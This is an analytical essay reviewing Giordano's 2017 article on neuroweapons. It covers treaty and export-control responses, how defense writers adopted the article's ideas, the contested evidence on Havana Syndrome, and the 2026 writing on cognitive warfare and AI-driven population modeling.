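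This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that surveillance can replace law. An agency that discovers an army spraying sedatives in a test chamber can accuse the army of a violation only if the treaty forbids the work. For drugs, tighter rules and better intelligence would reinforce each other. Crowley and Dando's book offers less on devices because its subject is chemicals, and Giordano has the better case for surveillance there.

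### Ethics and the four-step risk assessment

Giordano discusses ethics in about a paragraph. He asks how far anyone should, and realistically can, regulate international brain research. He thinks ethical ideals are useful for writing adaptable guidelines and policies, but are "not conclusive" because they are so flexible. Research moves between health care and military use, and public health, politics and war have different ethical standards, so he wants people to examine each use carefully.

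He also says that the Biological Weapons Convention should continue to revise its definitions of a bioweapon and of what someone could turn into one, and should set criteria for assessing brain research. Shared criteria would be useful, but new definitions could do harm if they replaced the treaty's broad language with a list, since states could then claim that anything not listed was legal. Magnetic coils would also be out of place in a treaty about germs and toxins. A separate agreement on devices would make more sense, but he doesn't propose one.

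For the modeling and war games, Giordano cites a paper of his own that appeared online in 2016. It sets out a procedure called the operational neuroethical risk assessment and mitigation paradigm, or ONRAMP. Giordano's slides from a later talk, which word the name slightly differently, give four steps:

1. Evaluate what the technology can and can't do.
2. Evaluate how someone might use it.
3. Assess the benefits, risks and harms.
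4. Consider all of this in the context where the use would take place.

Two sets of questions add detail to the steps, and global-e's *Toward a New Neuroethics in a Multipolar and Multicultural World* (2020) reproduces both sets from the paper. The first covers what the technology is, why anyone wants it, who would receive it, when and where, and how fair access and later care would be funded. The second covers the technology's capacities, the consequences of using it, its effect on people's character and identity, the social context, continuity of care, and consent.

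The procedure works fairly well for a stimulator that an army wants to give its own tired drone operators, because it covers the right questions. Whoever follows it would have to establish that the device helps, decide who should wear it and for how long, and compare the benefit with side effects such as riskier choices. They would also have to ask whether a soldier can refuse and who will treat problems that appear after discharge, which a commander in a hurry might otherwise skip.

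The procedure is much less suited to a weapon. Its questions about consent and continuing care come from medicine, and an enemy soldier is not asked for consent or given continuing care. The four steps also include no scoring system and no condition under which the answer must be no, so two careful people could follow them and disagree. The slides add the more military purpose of finding threat scenarios and planning for "preemption, preparation, response, and amelioration". Preemption could easily contribute to the arms race that Giordano warns about.

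Giordano explains his reasons more fully in *Neurotechnological Progress*. He thinks a purely precautionary approach forbids too much and a permissive one offers guidance too late, so he wants people to prepare by keeping up with the science and appraising it realistically. He also admits that modeling becomes difficult beyond 10 to 15 years, because science and society keep changing each other, and that this is especially true of military uses. So the war games might help a government plan its next few budgets, but they can't establish whether a rival will have a working device in 2040.

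### What governments have done since 2017

The clearest change came in the chemical weapons treaty, whose member states decided on December 1, 2021, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the treaty's exception for law enforcement. Russia, which had used such a drug in the Moscow theater siege, voted against the decision. CBW Magazine describes it as settling at least one method of delivery, so states could still argue about others, such as darts. The decision supports Crowley and Dando's approach because states narrowed a gap that involved medical drugs by agreeing on how to read the existing treaty, without rewriting its definitions.

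Later that month, the US Commerce Department added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to them. The department said they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". This looks like the kind of finding that the surveillance Giordano advocates would produce, and it concerns military research institutes, which are among the easier places to look. But the department published no description of a weapon and no test results, and "purported" leaves open whether one existed. The listing reflects American suspicion, but it is only weak evidence of a Chinese capability.

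Export controls on the technology itself have moved slowly. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that the Commerce Department has asked industry about controls on brain-computer interfaces and that the European Union is working on its own rules, but they consider both efforts preliminary. Officials would have to decide which devices or components to restrict without keeping treatments from patients. Existing EU controls on dual-use goods are also light. DeFranco and colleagues cite European figures showing that these goods make up about 20 percent of EU exports and that only 2.4 percent of them need a license.

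Talks on the Biological Weapons Convention have achieved less. The United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001, and the subject then stalled for two decades. In December 2022, member states set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on verification and scientific developments, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. Its December 2024 session ended without agreement even on more modest plans for scientific advice and international cooperation. Giordano's request for revised definitions therefore depends on a body that has struggled to agree on much easier proposals.

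American policy on dual-use research has become broader and less settled. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy to replace those of 2012 and 2014, with a longer list of pathogens and toxins. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, and that deadline passed without a new policy. The 2024 policy covered only pathogens and toxins, so it would not have applied to brain stimulators.

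In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. That month, Mantellassi and Madziwa observed that rules were developing for civilian uses and that uses in war might need equivalent ones. Disarmament bodies had hardly discussed brain devices, apart from a brief mention in a Security Council briefing that Switzerland organized in 2024.

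Weapons that fall outside both conventions are still subject to the general law of armed conflict, which forbids targeting civilians or harming them out of proportion to the military gain. William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, has written a book on the law of brain technologies in warfare. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that if a soldier's brain and a computer jointly control a weapon, and the soldier can't tell the machine's suggestions from his own thoughts, a court may struggle to decide who is responsible for an unlawful attack. They describe the legal questions as theoretical for now.

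## How defense writers took up the article and its ideas, 2017 to 2026

Direct references to "Battlescape Brain" are rare. The clearest comes from its publisher, HDIAC, which recorded a two-part podcast of its analyst Mara Kiernan interviewing Giordano about neuroweapons and named the article in its summary of the second part. Giordano himself seems to have given the article little attention. He and two co-authors didn't cite it in the 52 notes to their 2020 paper on neuroweapons, although they cited a 2019 piece from the same journal. He also left it out when he listed five of his own works under a January 2026 commentary. The article's ideas spread much more widely than the article itself, mostly through his talks and later papers.

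### Talks, a podcast and PRISM

On April 17, 2017, Giordano and DiEuliis briefed the Joint Staff's Strategic Multilayer Assessment program by teleconference. NSI's *How Developments in Brain Science Afford Military Utility* (2017), the public notice of the talk, links it to two recent attacks, the use of sarin in Syria and the murder of Kim Jong-nam, half brother of North Korea's ruler, with the nerve agent VX. Both poisons are decades old, so the attacks were good evidence that governments will still target the nervous system but had no bearing on whether newer methods work.

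Giordano also spoke that year at a conference of the Army's Mad Scientist initiative, which studies the far future of war. In a podcast that the Modern War Institute at West Point recorded afterwards, he called the brain "the new battlescape of the twenty-first century". He lectured to cadets and faculty there in 2018, and the institute wrote more cautiously about that talk, saying that the brain "might even become part of the battlespace".

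Giordano went well beyond the article in some of his talks. His slides for another defense audience list drugs for "affiliative enhancement", which presumably means making people friendlier, and devices inside the body for identifying people and gaining access to them. Each gets a line or two, and the slides don't indicate whether anyone has made such drugs or devices.

DeFranco and colleagues published the fullest restatement of the article in January 2020 in PRISM, a National Defense University journal. They kept the 2017 list of six things to watch almost unchanged and added gene editing, nanomaterials and large collections of biological data.

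They expect CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, to help people create new microbes that attack the brain, and dismiss its technical limits as "speed bumps". Nanoparticles could carry drugs, toxins or genetic material into the brain. Some resemble the body's own molecules so closely that investigators would struggle to detect them.

The notes to the passage on nanotechnology are not very reliable. DeFranco and colleagues cite two works for the statement that nanotechnology has improved brain imaging and drug delivery, and one is a review of nanotechnology in concrete. They support the claim that genes can be altered in the adult brain with a mouse study whose title is about targeting cancers. Researchers do use nanoparticles to get drugs into animals' brains, so these mistakes don't invalidate the argument. But a reader can't use the notes to judge how close anyone is to building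 a weapon.

The section on data is more original. DeFranco and colleagues describe two dangers from "neurodata", meaning information about people's brains and nervous systems. An attacker could alter the data to change how others treat someone, or use it to design a way to harm a particular person or group. For example, a hacker could edit a general's medical file to suggest early dementia, and the general might lose a command even though his brain was unharmed. That attack needs only a badly protected hospital computer, so it is much more plausible today than a drug or microbe tailored to one person's biology. The PRISM article doesn't show that anyone has the science to make such a weapon.

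### From a coming threat to "neurowar"

In *Neurowar Is Here!*, a December 2021 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Air Force officers Gramm and Branagan argue that war on the brain has already begun and that China, Russia, or both have probably used neuroweapons. This is a bolder claim than Giordano made in 2017. They rely on unclassified sources about Chinese and Russian research and military thinking. Their main case is Havana Syndrome, a set of unexplained symptoms that American officials first reported in Cuba in late 2016 and later in many other countries.

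Much like Giordano, Gramm and Branagan want national security agencies to make their staff more aware of the danger and intelligence agencies to track foreign brain technology. They also want the United States to work out how it would respond to an attack, and to decide whether to develop technology that impairs an opponent's brain. To their credit, they leave that last question open even though they are very sure that rivals are ahead.

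Gramm and Branagan's thesis calls the Havana Syndrome incidents "attacks" from the first sentence of its abstract, though this wasn't settled. Its introduction opens with CIA director William Burns admitting in July 2021, "We still don't know for sure". The CNN reporter Lillis writes in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (2026) that Burns had begun the job expecting to find Russia responsible. He gradually changed his mind as analysts kept telling him they had no definitive evidence against any state.

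The same two officers, their thesis adviser Shannon Houck and an Army colonel made the case to special operations forces that month in *Changing Hearts and Brains* (Houck, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2021). Because the two works share authors, they don't independently support each other. Houck and colleagues write that more than 40 US government employees were affected in Cuba and that doctors diagnosed brain damage in 24. They also quote Giordano, whom they describe as one of the scientists the State Department appointed to investigate. In a 2018 briefing to a Special Operations Command group, he said the incidents seemed to be "a beta test of some type of a viable neuroweapon".

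Houck and colleagues recommend that special operations forces start training on neuroweapons at once, fund research on how these weapons impair people and how to detect their use, and write doctrine for using or resisting them. They think these troops are unusually exposed because they work in small groups in many countries (as many as 141 in 2019). Some training would be cheap and sensible even if the threat proved small, because a soldier who reports sudden symptoms early gives doctors a better chance of finding the cause.

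They are wrong, though, to say that no national law or international agreement restricts the weaponization of the brain, and that the biological and chemical treaties merely hint at future bans. They count incapacitating chemicals as neuroweapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans those in war.

By 2023 some Army medical staff wanted to add neuroweapons to medics' training on chemical, biological and nuclear injuries. They accepted that nobody had verified any explanation for the Havana cases, but argued that military doctors couldn't diagnose or treat the injuries such weapons might cause. The proposal is strongest for the older weapons, because a medic who recognizes nerve-agent poisoning can save a life with atropine, and botulism has an antitoxin. For a suspected energy weapon there is no specific test or treatment to teach, so the training would amount to recording symptoms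 carefully and sending the patient on quickly.

### Havana Syndrome as proof

The first Havana cases occurred around the time Giordano was finishing the article, but newspapers didn't report them until August 2017, after HDIAC had published it, so they weren't part of his original evidence. Later writers made Havana their main example because it seemed to show that someone had used a device against an opponent, and the article had no such case.

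Giordano has long favored directed energy, meaning a beam or pulse of radio waves, microwaves or sound, as the explanation for Havana Syndrome. *Substrate Vulnerability*, in Small Wars Journal, lists among its references his 2024 article "Directed energy remains key suspect behind Havana Syndrome". "Key suspect" is a weaker phrase than "beta test".

The idea that microwave pulses caused the symptoms reported in Havana has some physical basis. A short pulse can slightly warm tissue in the head. The tissue expands and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear, and the person hears a click or buzz that nobody else hears. Volunteers have heard these sounds in laboratories, and many of the officials in Havana described strange directional sounds. But this effect doesn't show that microwaves can cause months of dizziness and memory loss, and researchers can't ethically test stronger pulses on volunteers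 to find out.

Doctors' evidence of brain injury has weakened as the studies have improved. In 2018 a University of Pennsylvania team described 21 people from the embassy who seemed to have injuries to widespread brain networks without a blow to the head, but it had no comparison group. In 2019 researchers at the same university scanned 40 patients and 48 healthy people. The patients had less white matter on average, though the researchers were unsure whether the difference mattered clinically.

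The National Institutes of Health published two larger comparisons in 2024. In one, researchers scanned 81 affected people and 48 controls and found no significant differences after correcting for the large number of measurements. In the other, 86 affected people performed about as well as 30 controls on most tests of hearing, vision and thinking, and had similar blood markers. But they had worse balance and more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress. The researchers diagnosed 24 of the 86 with functional neurological disorders, in which the nervous system works badly without visible structural damage.

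These results are evidence against lasting, visible brain injury in most of the people studied. They can't rule out an injury that healed before the scan or one that a scanner can't detect, and some people were first tested long after they fell ill. NIH also stopped the research in August 2024 after an internal review found that people outside NIH had coerced some participants into joining. Normal scans also don't mean that the patients were pretending. A former officer with 26 years in US intelligence writes in War on the Rocks that they are still in painful recovery years after the incident and had to leave government.

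In 2022, an expert panel convened by the intelligence agencies said that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some cases of Havana syndrome. A year later, the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) reported that most of the agencies thought a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. Investigators had found "no credible evidence" that any adversary had a suitable weapon, according to WSVN's *Intel agencies no sign adversaries behind Havana syndrome*. They had also found signs that rival governments were confused by the allegations and suspected an American plot. This is close to the spiral of mutual suspicion that Giordano's article warned about, and it may have arisen even though neither side had a weapon.

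The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) kept the overall judgment, but two of the seven agencies now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed a device capable of causing some of the symptoms. One of those two saw the same chance that someone had used it in a small number of cases. Lillis reports that in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the government secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The purchase suggests that a portable source of such pulses is possible, but it isn't evidence that one was near any of the patients.

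In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, rescinded both assessments. Her office told the agencies that analysts had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative views and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, presumably the NIH's. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the retraction and said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented his agency's work, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had been making similar complaints since 2024.

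If those complaints are right, the government no longer has a sound basis for saying that foreign involvement was very unlikely. But it still hasn't shown that involvement was likely, and Gabbard's office offered no new finding about who or what caused the symptoms. Officials had also said earlier that other causes explained the vast majority of cases, which would leave only a small group that a weapon could have caused.

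The government is still investigating Havana syndrome. Cody (2026) reports in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* that in July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel and renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. Cody takes this as a sign that officials regard directed energy as a security concern. They evidently do, but the team's name reflects what it intends to study and is poor evidence of what it has found. Biddle (2026) reports in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* that a government task force has also brought in Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking company that has boasted it can pinpoint CIA officials. Presumably investigators hope to learn whose phones were near the people who fell ill.

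That autumn a new book renewed the case against Russia. Alvarado (2026), in *Russian Involvement Suggested in Havana Syndrome and Alleged U.S. Cover-Up Uncovered*, summarizes the Guardian's account of the book, which describes links to Russian operatives, a purported microwave device and an alleged American cover-up. The presence of operatives near the scene would be useful circumstantial evidence, especially if their movements matched several incidents. Investigators would still have to connect a working device to a particular person's symptoms, which nobody has publicly done.

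The Havana cases are therefore too weak as evidence for the claims that the thesis and the special operations article base on them. They do fit Giordano's 2017 prediction of a "ripple effect" in that a fairly small number of illnesses led to years of investigations, compensation payments and bitter distrust between intelligence officers and their own agencies. But frightening, unexplained illnesses would have caused the same disruption with or without a weapon, so the disruption isn't evidence of an attack.

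### Cognitive warfare and artificial intelligence in 2026

By 2026 Giordano had moved from Georgetown to the National Defense University and usually wrote about "cognitive warfare", the effort to change how opponents perceive, think and decide. The term covers much more than neuroweapons, and can include a false news story. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, a January commentary on a report by NATO's chief scientist, Giordano (2026) says he worked on the alliance's first studies of the subject from 2018.

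He divides the effects into three levels. The biological level is the nervous system, where the tools of the 2017 article belong. The psychological level is how people interpret what happens to them, and the social level is what holds a group together, such as trust in institutions. An attack can start at any level and spread to the others. For example, a drug that leaves people anxious might make them more receptive to a rumor, which might then divide a town.

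Giordano sees a role for artificial intelligence mainly at the two upper levels. He expects it to sort people into small groups by temperament, adjust messages as each group responds, run large numbers of fake accounts, and invent convincing experts or evidence. He adds that defenders could use similar methods to detect coordinated fake accounts. None of this requires a drug, an electrode or any knowledge of the brain. It is probably the easiest to use today of all the methods he discusses, but it has little to do with the neuroweapons in his 2017 article.

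The August paper, *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (Giordano and Schmidle, 2026), goes further in the same direction. Giordano and Robert Schmidle, a retired Marine lieutenant general who teaches at Arizona State University, acknowledge that most cognitive warfare currently works indirectly, through news, social media and conversation. They explain influence through the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and checks those predictions against what the senses take in. People readily accept a story that fits their expectations and may reject one that threatens their identity, even if it is accurate. This is a reasonable account of why propaganda works, but propagandists were effective for centuries without it. Giordano and Schmidle don't show that knowing the brain networks involved would make anyone better at persuasion.

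The paper repeats much of the 2017 argument, including the discussion of drugs, toxins, microbes and devices, and reuses the "assess, access and affect" formula from Giordano's related work. Giordano and Schmidle also want a National Neurotechnology Intelligence Program to continuously monitor foreign work. Unlike the surveillance Giordano proposed in 2017, it would concentrate on four named countries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

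Two of the additions depend on artificial intelligence. "Population neuroanalytics" would combine brain research with social, economic and behavioral data to find patterns across large groups. "Synthetic cognitive modeling" would then simulate people or whole populations, so that planners could test how the simulated public reacted to a crisis or a rumor. Giordano and Schmidle say such models could reveal declining trust or paths to radicalization. They accept that perfect prediction is unrealistic but think even imperfect prediction could give a significant advantage.

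An imperfect model's usefulness depends on how imperfect it is. A model slightly better than guessing could help an advertiser who sends a million messages and needs only a few more sales, but a commander who gets one chance to calm a city needs a much more accurate one. Giordano and Schmidle give no example of a model that correctly predicted what a population would do. They ask the Pentagon to develop rigorous ways of measuring cognitive effects, and it would be sensible to do this before creating the permanent center and ten-year research program they also recommend.

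Brain data raises a harder problem for Giordano, because he has warned about its misuse. In January 2026, Military Times published *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026), a report on a $1.2 million Air Force project with the company Neurable. Neurable sells headphones with sensors that record the brain's electrical activity. Its software learns which patterns accompany slow or inaccurate work and suggests a break when they appear. The Air Force wants to know whether headsets or helmets could track service members' mental fitness in a similar way.

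Giordano told Sternstein that compulsory use of such devices could create "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control". He wanted troops and veterans to be able to refuse without penalty, during and after their service, and to know whether they would get care if something went wrong. He also worried about implants that use artificial intelligence to restore sight, because an enemy who hacked one could corrupt what a soldier sees. Neurable's co-founder replied that a hacker couldn't make sense of the company's data. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, thinks this is true only for now, because better software may later extract more from old recordings and trace them to individuals.

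Giordano's strictest condition was that the military use a person's brain data "only" for that person's wellbeing. Seven months later, he and Schmidle asked the Pentagon to build a system that would combine "behavioral, informational, sociological, and neurocognitive datasets" for operations and analysis. They called for legal and ethical safeguards but didn't specify any. If the system included recordings from a pilot's headset, planners would be using them for purposes other than the pilot's wellbeing, and the combined data would be an obvious target for the kind of theft and tampering that Giordano, DeFranco and DiEuliis described in 2020.
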